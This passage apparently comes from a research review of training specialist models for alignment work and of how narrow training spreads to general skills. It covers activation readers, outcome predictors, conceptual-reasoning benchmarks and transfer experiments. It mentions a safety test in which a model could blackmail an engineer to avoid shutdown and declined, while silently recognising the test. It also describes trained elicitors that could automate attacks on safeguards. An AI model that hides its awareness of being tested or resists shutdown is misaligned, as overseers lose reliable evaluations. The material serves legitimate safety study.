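Always guessing the average activation gives an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives an FVE of 1. In a made-up example, if the reconstruction error is 0.15 and guessing the average gives an error of 0.50, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70.

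The two models could score well by using a private code that makes no sense to a person. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both on ordinary summaries of text, which gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and then penalised descriptions that drifted too far in style. Reinforcement learning raised the FVE to between 0.6 and 0.8. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered it only slightly, so the models had probably not developed much of a code.

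Some of the descriptions led to discoveries that the researchers could check. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had fixated on Russian as the user's first language long before it began its answer. This led the researchers to look for, and find, training examples in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

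The method is also relevant to audits in which the model recognises the test without saying so. In one safety test, Claude could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. It declined, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but the descriptions of its activations did. Because nobody can directly observe what the model believed, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions in ways that should make it more or less suspicious, such as making the scenarios more realistic. The measured awareness moved in the expected direction each time. They also report that auditing agents with access to these descriptions were better than agents using other methods at finding the cause of a deliberately misaligned model's behaviour. The agents could succeed without searching the model's training data, a step that had been key for Anthropic's investigator in July 2025.

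The descriptions contain many false details, and training did not make them less frequent. The researchers trust broad themes more than specific claims, especially themes that recur over several neighbouring words. In a classification test, training raised the accuracy of predictions based on the descriptions only from 83% to 86%. The researchers expect a model given the original text to do well on all of their tests of this kind, so those tests do not show that the activations are necessary.

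That may explain why such readers succeeded with secret words, which are in the target's weights and never appear in the conversation, but added nothing in CHIVE, where the predictor already had the conversation.

Other specialist models describe smaller parts of a model. Transluce, a research organisation, has trained models to describe single neurons, the units that make up a network. Each of these models receives passages that strongly activate a neuron and writes a short phrase about what they share. A second model uses the phrase to predict how the neuron will respond to other text, and the accuracy of the prediction measures the quality of the phrase. Choi and colleagues, also at Transluce, trained a reader model to describe what another model infers about its user.

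### Training a model to provoke behaviour

Auditors can also train a specialist model to draw out a specified behaviour from a target model. They describe the behaviour, such as inventing a source. The specialist writes a prompt, the target replies, and a judge scores how clearly the reply shows the behaviour. These scores then guide the specialist's reinforcement learning. Auditors usually have to reward variety too, or the specialist will keep repeating one successful strategy.

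Petri's auditor already does a similar job with instructions alone, so a fair baseline for a trained specialist is the same model with a good prompt and as many attempts. Training is worthwhile only if the specialist beats that baseline. If the specified behaviour is giving instructions for a weapon, the specialist becomes an automated tool for attacking other models' safeguards. For some of these behaviours, one measurement reflects both the alignment gain and the hazardous gain.

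### Predicting which idea will work

The specialists described so far are used to study existing models. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, trained a model to help researchers choose which experiments to run, since many promising ideas fail. The model is given descriptions of two ideas and a set of benchmarks that define the research goal, and it predicts which idea will win on more of the benchmarks. In one example, the ideas are two methods of getting a chatbot to break its rules, and the better method is the one that succeeds more often.

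Claude 3.5 Sonnet extracted the data, which consist of ideas and their results, from papers published at conferences on language processing, machine learning, computer vision and robotics. Wen and colleagues compared only ideas from the same paper, because different papers often use different settings. They removed ties and any pair with fewer than three benchmarks, which left 6,000 pairs for training and 1,585 for testing. Every test pair included an idea published after June 1, 2024, the knowledge cutoff of their base model, GPT-4.1. Students checked the test pairs against the papers, and the share of wrong labels they found fell from 11% to 2.5% over four rounds.

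The system first searches for related papers from before the cut-off date, summarises them and discards those that look irrelevant. In a trial on 600 pairs, GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning scored 42.0% with no papers, 38.8% with summaries based on abstracts and 53.0% with summaries of full papers. The score rose only with summaries of full papers, and even then it was close to chance. This trial measures what retrieved literature can add better than anything the chatbot's users reported.

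Fine-tuning made a much larger difference, raising the score of GPT-4.1 with retrieval from 51.9% to 77% on the full test set. The training data showed only which idea had won. Training the model on its own written reasoning did not help, perhaps because a model that is nearly guessing produces poor reasoning. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker model, improved only from 45.0% to 53.7% on the same data. The benefit of targeted training can therefore depend heavily on the model's general ability.

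The scoring rule may understate how good GPT-4.1 was before fine-tuning. Models sometimes favour whichever idea comes first, so Wen and colleagues asked each question twice with the order reversed, and counted an answer as correct only if the model was right both times. A model that guessed at random each time would score 25%. If GPT-4.1 contradicted itself on 30% of pairs and was right on 74% of the others, it would score 0.70 × 0.74, or about 52%. Some of the gain from fine-tuning could come from greater consistency, which is useful but isn't the same as better research judgement.

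A model could also do well through a shortcut, by recognising which idea was the paper's own, because researchers rarely publish a method that loses to the methods they compare it with. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy was about the same whether the newer idea won or lost. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas did not mislead the system either. They then tested 289 other shortcuts suggested by a language model. Average accuracy was 81.3% where the shortcut pointed to the right answer and 68.5% where it did not. The system is somewhat more likely to pick complex and specialised ideas, but none of these shortcuts seems to account for most of its success.

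As a human baseline, 25 language-processing researchers judged 45 test pairs. Five researchers covered each of five topics, one of which was alignment.

| Predictor | Correct out of 45 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of five experts | 22 | 48.9% |
| Best expert on each topic | 27 | 60.0% |
| Fine-tuned system | 29 | 64.4% |

The system clearly beat the majority vote, but it beat the best experts by only two pairs. The second comparison favours the experts, because Wen and colleagues chose the best ones using the same 45 pairs. The experts spent about nine minutes on each judgement, less than a researcher would normally spend before committing weeks of work. With only 45 pairs, the 95% interval for the system's accuracy runs from about 50% to 77%.

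The most demanding test used ideas that had never appeared online. An earlier study had collected 35 ideas for prompting methods, half from an AI agent and half from human experts, and researchers had spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each one. Wen and colleagues paired each idea with its baseline, which left 33 pairs after they removed ties. The system got 21 right, or 63.6%. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. A rule such as always choosing the baseline might also beat 50%, but Wen and colleagues do not report how such a rule would do. The result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that the system can judge really new ideas.

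Later work suggests that the specialist need not be a large model. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small fine-tuned models matched or beat frontier models at a similar task, using results from public leaderboards in natural language processing. The paper also proposes using such models as a source of rewards for AI research agents, but acknowledges that more experiments are needed to measure how much the predictions help in choosing ideas.

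### Is this judgement specific to alignment?

Very little about the outcome predictor is specific to alignment. Its training pairs cover robots and image recognition as well as jailbreaks, and Wen and colleagues describe their aim as speeding up empirical AI research in general. They give one accuracy figure for the experts' five topics combined, so it is unclear how well the system predicts the outcomes of alignment ideas. It also needs benchmarks to define success, so it cannot judge an argument about whether a model is safe to release.

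Suppose a team can test only one idea from each of 100 pairs. It would pick the better idea about 50 times by flipping a coin, and about 64 times by using a predictor that is right 64% of the time. Those 14 extra successes would help a team improving a model's coding as much as a team improving its honesty.

Activation readers are much narrower. A company could use one to find faulty training data, as Anthropic did, and that helps to build better products. But a reader of activations does little for someone who wants to hack a server or choose a training method. The existing specialists compare as follows:

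| Specialist | Likely users outside alignment | Tests of general or hazardous capability before and after |
|---|---|---|
| AISafety.info chatbot | Anyone who replaces the database with other texts | None reported, though the model's weights do not change |
| Activation Oracles | Developers examining what a model has learned | None in the main experiments |
| Natural language autoencoders | Developers tracing faults in training | The tests during training measured only the explanations |
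| Outcome predictor | Almost anyone who tests AI ideas on benchmarks | None |

Without such tests, nobody can calculate a spillover ratio *k* for these models. A model can also have many uses without having gained many skills. The outcome predictor learned only to choose between two descriptions, which may have left GPT-4.1's coding and biology abilities unchanged. Its main route of spillover is that capability researchers can use it as it is. Transfer also seems unlikely to matter much in practice for the activation readers. The reader is a separate copy, so its training does not change the model that the company sells, and nobody has to use it for anything else. In the natural language autoencoders, writing quality declined during training, which is at least a sign that practice at this job does not improve everything.

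The predictor makes it unusually easy to measure how specific a research skill is. Researchers could train one copy of a model only on pairs of safety ideas and test it on vision and robotics, where benchmarks already exist. For comparison, they would train a second copy on the same number of robotics pairs, and they would run the same tests of general and hazardous skills before and after training. If the safety-trained copy predicted robotics results nearly as well as the robotics-trained one, research judgement would be mostly a single skill, and there would be little hope of improving it for alignment alone.

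## Benchmarks of conceptual reasoning and their link to general capability

The outcome predictor doesn't help with questions that no benchmark will settle, such as how an AI far more capable than any human would behave. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) call a question conceptual if nobody has realistic access to the correct answer or a widely accepted method for reaching it, but people can still make progress by weighing arguments. Most philosophical questions fit this definition, but the question of whether a chemical causes cancer doesn't, because scientists know how to find out.

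Supporters of targeting propose conceptual reasoning more often than any other skill. Greenblatt and Stastny want to target it so that a developer can hand safety work to a weaker model. Cooper and colleagues, who announced the Conceptual Reasoning Index, want to target it because models lag at tasks that nobody can check by experiment or proof. They cite an early 2026 finding by METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, that agents had much worse judgement than human experts. In a forum version of the announcement, Cooper adds that safety work deals with AIs unlike anything people have seen, and that people may have to get some of this work right the first time.

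According to Chi Nguyen, one of the project's researchers, it grew out of a narrower interest in AI assistants for studying how agents might cooperate without any causal contact, an almost entirely conceptual subject. In *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available*, the team said it aimed to get useful assistants for conceptual safety research sooner, relative to AIs' general capabilities. Nguyen believes that conceptual research helps many safety applications more than it helps capability research, which amounts to expecting a low spillover ratio *k*. The team, now at Redwood Research, was still planning to publish the full argument for this in August 2026.

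### Rating arguments instead of conclusions

People who disagree about a conclusion can often agree about whether an argument is good. Nobody can mark a model right or wrong for accepting utilitarianism, the view that the best action is the one that produces the most total welfare. But suppose Alice defends utilitarianism and Bob objects that it fails when there are infinitely many people. His objection is sensible, but it would be nearly irrelevant if Alice had limited her claim to finite cases, and both sides could see that.

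LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation) is the largest part of the index and relies on this kind of agreement. It contains 560 position texts and 1,461 arguments against them, on topics including ethics, politics, decision theory and AI risk. Experts rate each argument from 0 to 1 on seven scales, and the model being tested rates them with the same instructions.

The two main scales are centrality and strength. Centrality is how much the position depends on the claims under attack, and strength is how far the argument refutes those claims. Their product is the share of a reader's confidence that the argument should remove. Suppose the position is that Z is 75% likely, because X and Y each have an independent 50% chance of being true and either one would make Z true. Refuting X would lower Z to 50%, a loss of one third, so an argument against X has a centrality of about 1/3. The other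 scales cover correctness, clarity, irrelevant material, focus on a single issue, and overall quality.

One position in the dataset claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. It argues that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, that all of her beliefs are true, and that Bertie therefore ought to marry Madeline. One critic objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". This objection is mistaken because the premise only states what she believes, and three experts gave it overall ratings of 0, 0 and 0.05. Another critic finds the moral claim in the second premise, since calling all her beliefs true endorses her moral beliefs as well. The experts rated this objection 0.95, 1 and 1. Claude Opus 4 gave the mistaken objection 0.9. Cooper and colleagues describe this as a fairly typical failure, in which a model reaches the wrong conclusion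 without thinking very much.

Epoch AI explains that a model's LMCA score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. A model whose ratings were always half the experts' average would still score 100, because correlation ignores differences of scale. Correlation avoids a problem Cooper and colleagues had in 2025, when they measured the squared error of the ratings and found that only a few frontier models did better than giving every argument the dataset's average rating.

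### How much of the score is the experts' opinion

Emery Cooper rated all but 16 of the 1,461 arguments, so a high score mostly means agreeing with her. To find out how personal her judgement was, the team had four people rate the same 52 arguments, and two others rate some of them. The raters then spent seven or eight hours discussing their differences, with instructions not to change a rating merely because someone else disagreed.

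Individual raters' final ratings were close to the group's average, differing from it by 0.058 to 0.069 on a weighted average of the errors across the scales. Their ratings before the discussion had differed from it by 0.081 to 0.127, and the ratings from GPT-5, the best model at the time, differed by 0.169. Most of the large initial disagreements came from reading the texts differently.

The experts' ratings still depended partly on intuition. One position is that poverty does not reduce a person's freedom, because only interference by other people can. A critic compares somebody born without legs to somebody whose government removed their legs at birth, and finds it odd to call only the second person unfree to walk. Four experts rated this critique 0.35, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78 overall, and discussion did not resolve the difference. The raters also worked together and shared an interest in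 decision theory, so philosophers from another tradition might agree with them less. The team estimates from the agreement among the raters that a perfect judge would score about 85 on LMCA.

A model can also score points by recognising who wrote an argument, without following it. Cooper and colleagues warn that the model-written arguments are disproportionately weak and that the long arguments they wrote themselves are almost always strong.

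### Consistency and decision theory

ACCoRD (Assessment of Consistency in Conceptual Reasoning Domains) collects probabilities or preferences from separate copies of a model and checks whether they are consistent with each other, which requires no expert opinion about the answers. For any two claims A and B, the probability that A is true must be at least as high as the probability that both are true. In an invented example, a model fails if one copy gives a 30% chance that future AIs will be conscious, while another gives a 40% chance that they will be conscious and that people will know it.

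Models wrote nearly 14,000 such constraints, of 18 types, and the index uses the 567 that the researchers checked and approved. Failing many of them is a good reason to distrust a model's reasoning, but passing them is weaker evidence that the reasoning is sound, because a model can be consistent and wrong. A model that answered 50% to both questions about consciousness would pass that item.

DTBench tests decision theory, especially cases where an agent's choice reveals something about what similar agents will do. In another invented example, two copies of a program each choose between keeping $1 and sending the other copy $3, and they always choose alike. Causal decision theory recommends keeping the dollar, because one copy's choice cannot influence the other's and keeping always adds $1. Evidential decision theory recommends sending, because a copy that sends should expect to receive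 $3, while one that keeps should expect only $1.

The index uses 407 multiple-choice questions with objective answers, and a second expert checked every one. Philosophers disagree about which theory is right, but a question about which theory recommends a given action still has a correct answer. Another 130 questions cover the model's own attitudes and do not count toward the score. According to Epoch AI, random guessing gets 40% of the scored questions right.

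### Combining the parts

Each part runs from 0 for random guessing to 100 for the highest possible score, and the index is a weighted average:

CRI = 0.6 × LMCA + 0.2 × ACCoRD + 0.2 × DTBench

A model with hypothetical scores of 65, 75 and 95 would get 0.6 × 65 + 0.2 × 75 + 0.2 × 95 = 73 overall. With an LMCA ceiling of 85, the highest realistic overall score is 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91.

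On August 10, 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6 (95% interval ±2.1). Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the DTBench questions correctly, which is about 97 on the index's scale if the rescaling is linear ((98 − 40) / (100 − 40) = 0.967). DTBench scores therefore no longer distinguish the best models, and nearly all the room for improvement is in the other two parts. Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that LMCA will start to saturate in about a year.

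Results by model are also available for an earlier version of LMCA with 951 arguments, measured by weighted pairwise ranking error. For each pair of arguments against the same position, this measure checks whether the model gave the higher rating to the one that Cooper rated higher. If the model reversed the order, the error is the difference between Cooper's two ratings, and if it rated them equally, the error is half that difference. Reversing the two objections about Aunt Dahlia would give the maximum error of 1.0, whereas reversing two arguments that she rated 0.45 and 0.43 would give an error of only 0.02. In September 2025, GPT-5 had the lowest average error, 0.080, followed by o3-pro at 0.083 and Claude Opus 4.1 at 0.090. Random ratings had an error of 0.173, and GPT-4.1 nano, a very small model, did no better.

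### Attempts to raise the scores

The team worked extensively on prompts to get models to rate arguments more accurately. Cooper and colleagues say that putting worked examples in the prompt makes models reason more thoroughly and avoid some mistakes. Nguyen described plans for an AI critic that writes objections, and thought the team was close to one that could write high-quality comments for LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers post. The team has not published before-and-after scores for its prompts or a measured gain from any scaffold.

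*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes a fine-tuning experiment on Qwen 3.6-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights. The researchers asked the model to rate each argument with a single digit from 0 to 9, with no written reasoning, then averaged the digits, weighted by the probability the model gave each. This produced a stable rating in one step, and the experts did not have to write example reasoning for every argument.

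The researchers trained the model to spread its probability in a bell curve around the expert's rating, which penalized near misses much less than large errors. Training on the model's average rating alone would have let it put half its probability on 0 and half on 9, because the resulting average of 4.5 looks like a middling rating. The researchers repeated the training on five different training and test splits of the data.

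The trained model improved on the test arguments in all five, and closed about half the gap between the original Qwen and Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model. It often matched Claude Sonnet 4.5. Longer training did better still in the one division where the researchers tried it:

| Qwen 3.6-27B, one test set | Error in English | Error in Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1106 | 0.0980 |
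| After 3 passes through the data | 0.0758 | 0.0835 |
| After 12 passes | 0.0532 | 0.0547 |

The longer run used only 262 rated arguments. Halving the error with so little data suggests that the model already had most of the ability, which is the premise of elicitation.

Most of the gain came from recognising bad arguments. In one test set, the original model rated 29% of the model-written arguments that the expert considered almost worthless at 0.9 or higher, along with 10% of the equally poor human-written ones. The trained model rated none of them that highly. Because it could have simply learned to distrust fluent, confident prose, the researchers had the arguments rewritten, and the improvement remained. That rules out memorised wording but not every shortcut, since a cue such as the number of separate points could remain after a rewrite.

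The post gives no scores for mathematics, coding or any hazardous task before and after training, so nobody can calculate *k* from it. It also doesn't test whether the trained model can write better arguments. The researchers suggest using the judge to reward a second model for its reasoning, but they expect that model to find ways of fooling the judge.

In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) used LMCA to test four open models before and after training them to avoid large gambles with money and other resources. They hoped that a misaligned AI with this trait would accept payment instead of rebelling. LMCA scores changed little, and average scores on MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge, stayed within 1.5 percentage points of the original models' scores. The models' attitudes changed more. All four agreed somewhat less with evidential decision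 theory on DTBench's attitude questions and showed a stronger preference for immediate rewards on a separate test. The training was not meant to improve conceptual reasoning, so the results cannot show whether such an improvement would spread, but a team that does train for conceptual reasoning could run the same tests.

### One score for capability

Without such a test, the other available evidence comes from comparing conceptual scores across finished models. If the models that reason well about philosophy are always the same ones that do well at everything else, the index may add little to a measure of general capability.

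In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues applied this idea to safety benchmarks in general. They reduced many models' results on ordinary capability benchmarks to one capability score per model. This is usually done with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of benchmarks that captures the most variation between models. They then measured how closely each safety benchmark followed that score. If a benchmark follows it closely, a developer can report progress on safety by releasing a generally better model, which is the practice the title refers to.

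About half of the benchmarks were highly correlated with general capability, including tests of alignment, truthfulness, scalable oversight and resistance to fixed attacks. Tests of bias, calibration and resistance to attacks that adapt to the model had relatively low correlations. More capable models did significantly worse on sycophancy and on the risk of helping with weapons. These results describe models from 2024 and earlier, and companies have since changed how they train for several of these behaviours.

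The paper also concludes that alignment theory is a counterproductive guide for safety research and that empirical measurement should replace it. If so, better conceptual reasoning would be a poor goal. But correlations between benchmarks cannot establish the paper's conclusion, because they don't measure how useful the theory is.

### LMCA against the Epoch Capabilities Index

LMCA and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) allow the same comparison on a small scale, since the ECI already provides the single capability score. The table uses the ranking errors from 2025, Epoch AI's ECI values for three models, and the fixed ECI value of 150 for GPT-5.

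| Model | ECI | LMCA error | ECI minus mean | Error minus mean | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 142.67 | 0.122 | −3.42 | 0.01925 | −0.0658 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 144.63 | 0.115 | −1.46 | 0.01225 | −0.0179 |
| o3 | 147.06 | 0.094 | 0.97 | −0.00875 | −0.0085 |
| GPT-5 | 150.00 | 0.080 | 3.91 | −0.02275 | −0.0890 |
| Mean, or sum of products | 146.09 | 0.10275 | | | −0.1812 |

The correlation is the sum of the products, divided by the square root of the two sums of squared differences multiplied together:

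*r* = −0.1812 / √(30.06 × 0.001115) = −0.99

The correlation is negative because errors fall as capability rises. It is close to −1, the value at which all four models would lie on a straight line, so on this evidence LMCA measures almost nothing except general capability.

Adding one more model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, changes the correlation substantially, to −0.36. Claude has an ECI of 130 and an LMCA error of 0.103. Its error is lower than o1's, even though o1 scores almost 13 points higher on the ECI, or about eleven months of progress at the recent pace. With five models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.94 to 0.77, which is compatible with anything from a strong negative to a strong positive correlation.

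Even that figure may combine scores from different versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic released two versions in 2024, and the ranking error is for the October one, which the ECI value of 130 may not fit exactly. Cooper and colleagues scored both versions on their other measure, the weighted average of errors across the scales. On that measure, the correlation across the five models is −0.84 with the June version and −0.49 with the October version. Gemini's two figures may also come from different releases. A serious estimate would need dozens of models, with both figures for each model taken from the same version.

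In the wider 2025 ranking, newer and larger models within each company generally judged arguments better, which supports a close link between conceptual reasoning and general capability. The 2026 results suggest a slightly weaker link. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*, Epoch AI gave Opus 5 an ECI of 159 and Fable 5 an ECI of 161, yet Opus 5 came first on the conceptual index. The two-point difference could be noise. Muse Spark 1.2 and Gemini 3.6 Flash are similar cases, since each is its company's best model on many other benchmarks but not on this index.

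Cooper and colleagues also compared ten pairs of models with and without "thinking", the long private reasoning that companies train mainly on mathematics and code. In every pair, the model without thinking could still write out an analysis before giving its rating. Thinking lowered the ranking error in six pairs, raised it in three and left it unchanged in one, for an average improvement of about 0.001. Their best guess is that this training does not generalise to conceptual questions. However, six of the ten pairs compared the same model with thinking switched on and off, so anything the training had added to the weights was present in both conditions. The comparison also tests only whether gains spread from mathematics to philosophy, and they could spread more easily in the other direction.

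### Models that depart from the trend

A model above the trend line judges arguments better than its general capability predicts. On a chart of LMCA errors, where lower is better, it would fall below the line, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet does. Its developer may have trained it on more good argumentative writing, or trained it less to please users. The ECI might also explain the gap, since its score depends partly on the mathematics and coding that o1 was built for, and o1 may look weak at philosophy only in comparison. Or the model may share the raters' opinions.

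The fine-tuned Qwen judge is a better candidate because the researchers know what they changed. On the line through the four models in the table, error falls by about 0.006 for each ECI point. Qwen's error fell from 0.1106 to 0.0532, which on that line corresponds to a gain of about 9.5 ECI points. This comparison is rough because the line is based on only four models and an older set of arguments. If Qwen's ECI also rose with training, some of the gain was spillover, since error would be expected to fall in any better model. Otherwise, the training reduced the error without raising general capability as measured by ECI.

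The trend line cannot show which of these happened, because companies improve many skills at once. Conceptual scores and the best ECI have both risen roughly linearly since late 2024, so they would correlate even if they were unrelated. Comparing models released in the same month would remove only some of this effect.

Running Epoch AI's benchmarks on Qwen before and after the training would be more informative, along with tests of persuasion and strategic planning, where a better judge of arguments might be more dangerous. A model trained to write good arguments would be a fairer test than the existing judge, which learned only to output a digit and could therefore score lower on longer tasks even if its general capability hadn't declined.

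## Transfer experiments: what narrow training does to general skills

The researchers who trained Qwen to judge arguments did not report what else the training changed. Others have measured such effects for training in mathematics, logic puzzles, coding and office work. They train a model on one kind of task, then compare it with the original on tasks that were not part of the training, to see whether the training transferred or made the model forget something.

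The training method matters. Supervised fine-tuning has the model imitate given answers, which researchers often collect from a stronger model, while reinforcement learning rewards the model's own successful attempts. A common version of reinforcement learning compares several attempts at the same problem:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem. Two are correct and earn a reward of 1, and the other six earn 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Training strengthens whatever produced the correct attempts. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Reinforcement learning therefore builds on things the model can already do occasionally, whereas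 imitation can train it on outputs it has never produced.

### From logic puzzles to mathematics

The July 2026 critic of targeting cited transfer from logic puzzles to mathematics. *Logic-RL* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2025) is an example of this. In its puzzles, each person is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies. In one, Zoey says that Oliver is not a knight, and Oliver says that he is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave. The only consistent answer is that Zoey is a knave and Oliver is a knight.

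Xie and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, a model with 7 billion weights, with reinforcement learning on fewer than 5,000 generated puzzles with three to seven islanders. The reward depended on the final answer and on whether the model set out its reasoning in the required form. Average accuracy on puzzles with two to eight islanders rose from 19% to 89%. On puzzles with eight islanders, more than in any training example, it rose from 1% to 67%.

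The trained model also improved by 125% on AIME and 38% on AMC, two American mathematics competitions. These are relative gains, so 125% could mean a rise from 4% to 9% or from 20% to 45%. Xie and colleagues show the actual scores only in a chart.

During training, the model's answers grew from about 500 tokens to 2,000, and it checked its work and tried alternatives more often. Those habits are also useful in mathematics, which may explain the transfer. Length alone did not help, since answers in another run grew longer without becoming more accurate. When Xie and colleagues instead trained the model to imitate its own correct answers, accuracy on new puzzles rose only slightly, and the model increasingly failed on altered versions of puzzles it had solved. They caution that their puzzle set is small and the results may not extend to real mathematical or coding work on a large scale.

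Later researchers mostly dispute the interpretation of such results. Some doubt that transfer requires reinforcement learning, and others doubt that the training adds any new ability.

### Mathematics training and everything else

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 20 open models trained for reasoning. Most of the models that did well at mathematics failed to carry their gains over to other subjects. The training method predicted transfer better than the model's size or architecture. Gains from reinforcement learning usually spread, while models trained by imitation often got worse at tasks that need little reasoning.

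Those models also differed in their data and starting points, so Huan and colleagues ran a controlled comparison. They trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics questions. One copy imitated correct solutions from a larger model, and another received a reward for each correct final answer.

| Test | Untrained | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 (competition mathematics) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
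| GPQA (science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| CoQA (questions in conversation) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| HaluEval (recognising false content) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

Imitation worked almost as well as reinforcement learning for competition mathematics and slightly better for planning. But it damaged coding, instruction following and the ability to recognise false content, while reinforcement learning improved or preserved all three.

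Huan and colleagues summarise transfer with an index. For each test, they divide the change in score by the original score, then average these relative gains within a group of tests:

Transferability Index = 100 × (average relative gain outside mathematics) / (average relative gain in mathematics)

On tasks that need little reasoning, the reinforcement learning model had an average relative gain of 0.516, compared with 1.759 in mathematics, so its index is 29. The imitation model's index is −41.

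This index is the closest published measure to the spillover ratio *k*, since it divides the gain elsewhere by the gain on the target skill, and it has weaknesses that an estimate of *k* would share. Nearly nine tenths of the 0.516 comes from CoQA, where the untrained model scored only 10%. A model with no training in conversation may have known many of the answers but given them in the wrong form. Another copy, which imitated solutions without long reasoning, has an index of 742 for the group of tests that includes science, coding and planning. The figure is so high because the copy's planning score jumped while its gain in mathematics, the denominator, was very small. A targeted effort that barely improved alignment research could have an enormous *k* for the same reason.

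### Forgetting

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) studied why imitation causes more forgetting than reinforcement learning. The researchers trained a Qwen model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, then tested it on unrelated benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, coding and instruction following. They repeated this with dozens of training settings to compare models that had learned the new task equally well. Scores on the unrelated benchmarks hardly changed as reinforcement learning improved the model at the new task, but they fell as imitation did so, most sharply when the new task was mathematics.

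The amount of forgetting depended on how far the model's probabilities for different answers had moved from those of the original model, measured only on the new task. In the language models, this distance accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting. A toy experiment helps explain the link. A small network had to tell whether a handwritten digit was even or odd, and naming any even digit counted as correct for an even one, so many patterns of answers were equally good. Reinforcement learning settled on patterns close to what the network already did, while imitation reproduced the pattern in the labels. When Shenfeld and colleagues chose labels as close as possible to the network's existing answers, imitation caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

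*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also concludes that reinforcement learning preserves old skills mainly because the model learns from its own output. Some measures of how much a model has changed do not predict how much of its old skill it loses. Huan and colleagues measured how far the models' internal activations had moved. On tasks that need little reasoning, the distances were nearly equal (38.2 for imitation with long reasoning and 36.9 for reinforcement learning), but the scores were very different.

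Forgetting can weaken skills that alignment research needs, not just dangerous ones. Huan and colleagues' imitation model got worse at coding and following instructions, and an assistant for empirical alignment research needs both. This is a drawback even for somebody who wants an alignment specialist with no other talents and might therefore welcome some forgetting.

### When imitation transfers too

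Some of the forgetting may also be temporary. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) first reproduced the weak transfer by training Qwen3-14B-Base on about 20,000 mathematics solutions for one pass. They then continued for eight passes. Several scores outside mathematics fell at first, so an early test would have shown forgetting, but they later recovered and ended above those of the untrained model. Coding rose from 37.5% to 55.1%, science from 44.1% to 63.3%, and instruction following from 64.2% to 68.9%.

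The reasoning in the examples mattered more than their subject. Ren and colleagues trained the same model on long solutions to Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. Its AIME24 score rose from 14.7% to 41.7% and its coding score from 37.5% to 43.8%, though instruction following fell by about three points. When they instead trained it on mathematics solutions with the long reasoning removed, its AIME24 score rose only to 17.0%. The model had apparently learned from the long solutions to try an approach, notice that it failed and go back.

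Weaker models gained much less. InternLM2.5-20B went from 1.7% to 2.3% on AIME24 after the Countdown training. Ren and colleagues think such models copy the length of the reasoning without learning the procedure. Training on a widely used set of lower-quality solutions cut Qwen's coding score from 37.5% to 20.4%.

Ren and colleagues also compared eight passes through 2,500 examples with one pass through 20,000, keeping the number of training steps the same. Repeating the small set gave better results on nearly every test, including science (59.9% against 46.8%). Good alignment data are scarce, so developers would probably reuse what they have, and the small size of their datasets would not stop the gains from spreading to other skills.

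The usual comparison may also be unfair to imitation in the amount of data each method receives. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, point out that reinforcement learning normally uses several attempts at each problem, eight in their case, while imitation uses one solution. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on twelve general reasoning tasks. Reinforcement learning raised the average from 33.8 to 43.8. Imitation did about as well when trained on the same number of attempts, roughly 138,000, even though about 98,000 of them ended in a wrong answer. Imitation did better still with a mixture of sources.

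However, 90% of the best mixture came from a model that Hou and colleagues had already trained with reinforcement learning, so the imitating model may only have copied what the first model had learned that way. If so, an outsider with enough transcripts from a model specialized in alignment research could copy much of its general improvement without repeating the training. The untrained model had also scored only 9.2% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question, so some of the apparent transfer could again come from learning to answer in the right format.

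*Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites evidence on both sides. One finding it cites is that as few as ten examples with corrupted content can substantially improve reasoning, even though a model can't have learned much mathematics from them.

### From office work to software

Alignment agents work for hours with code and tools, so experiments on other agents are more relevant than experiments on exam questions. Two agent experiments from 2026 found wide transfer. Both come from Surge AI, which builds training tasks and has an interest in showing that they work.

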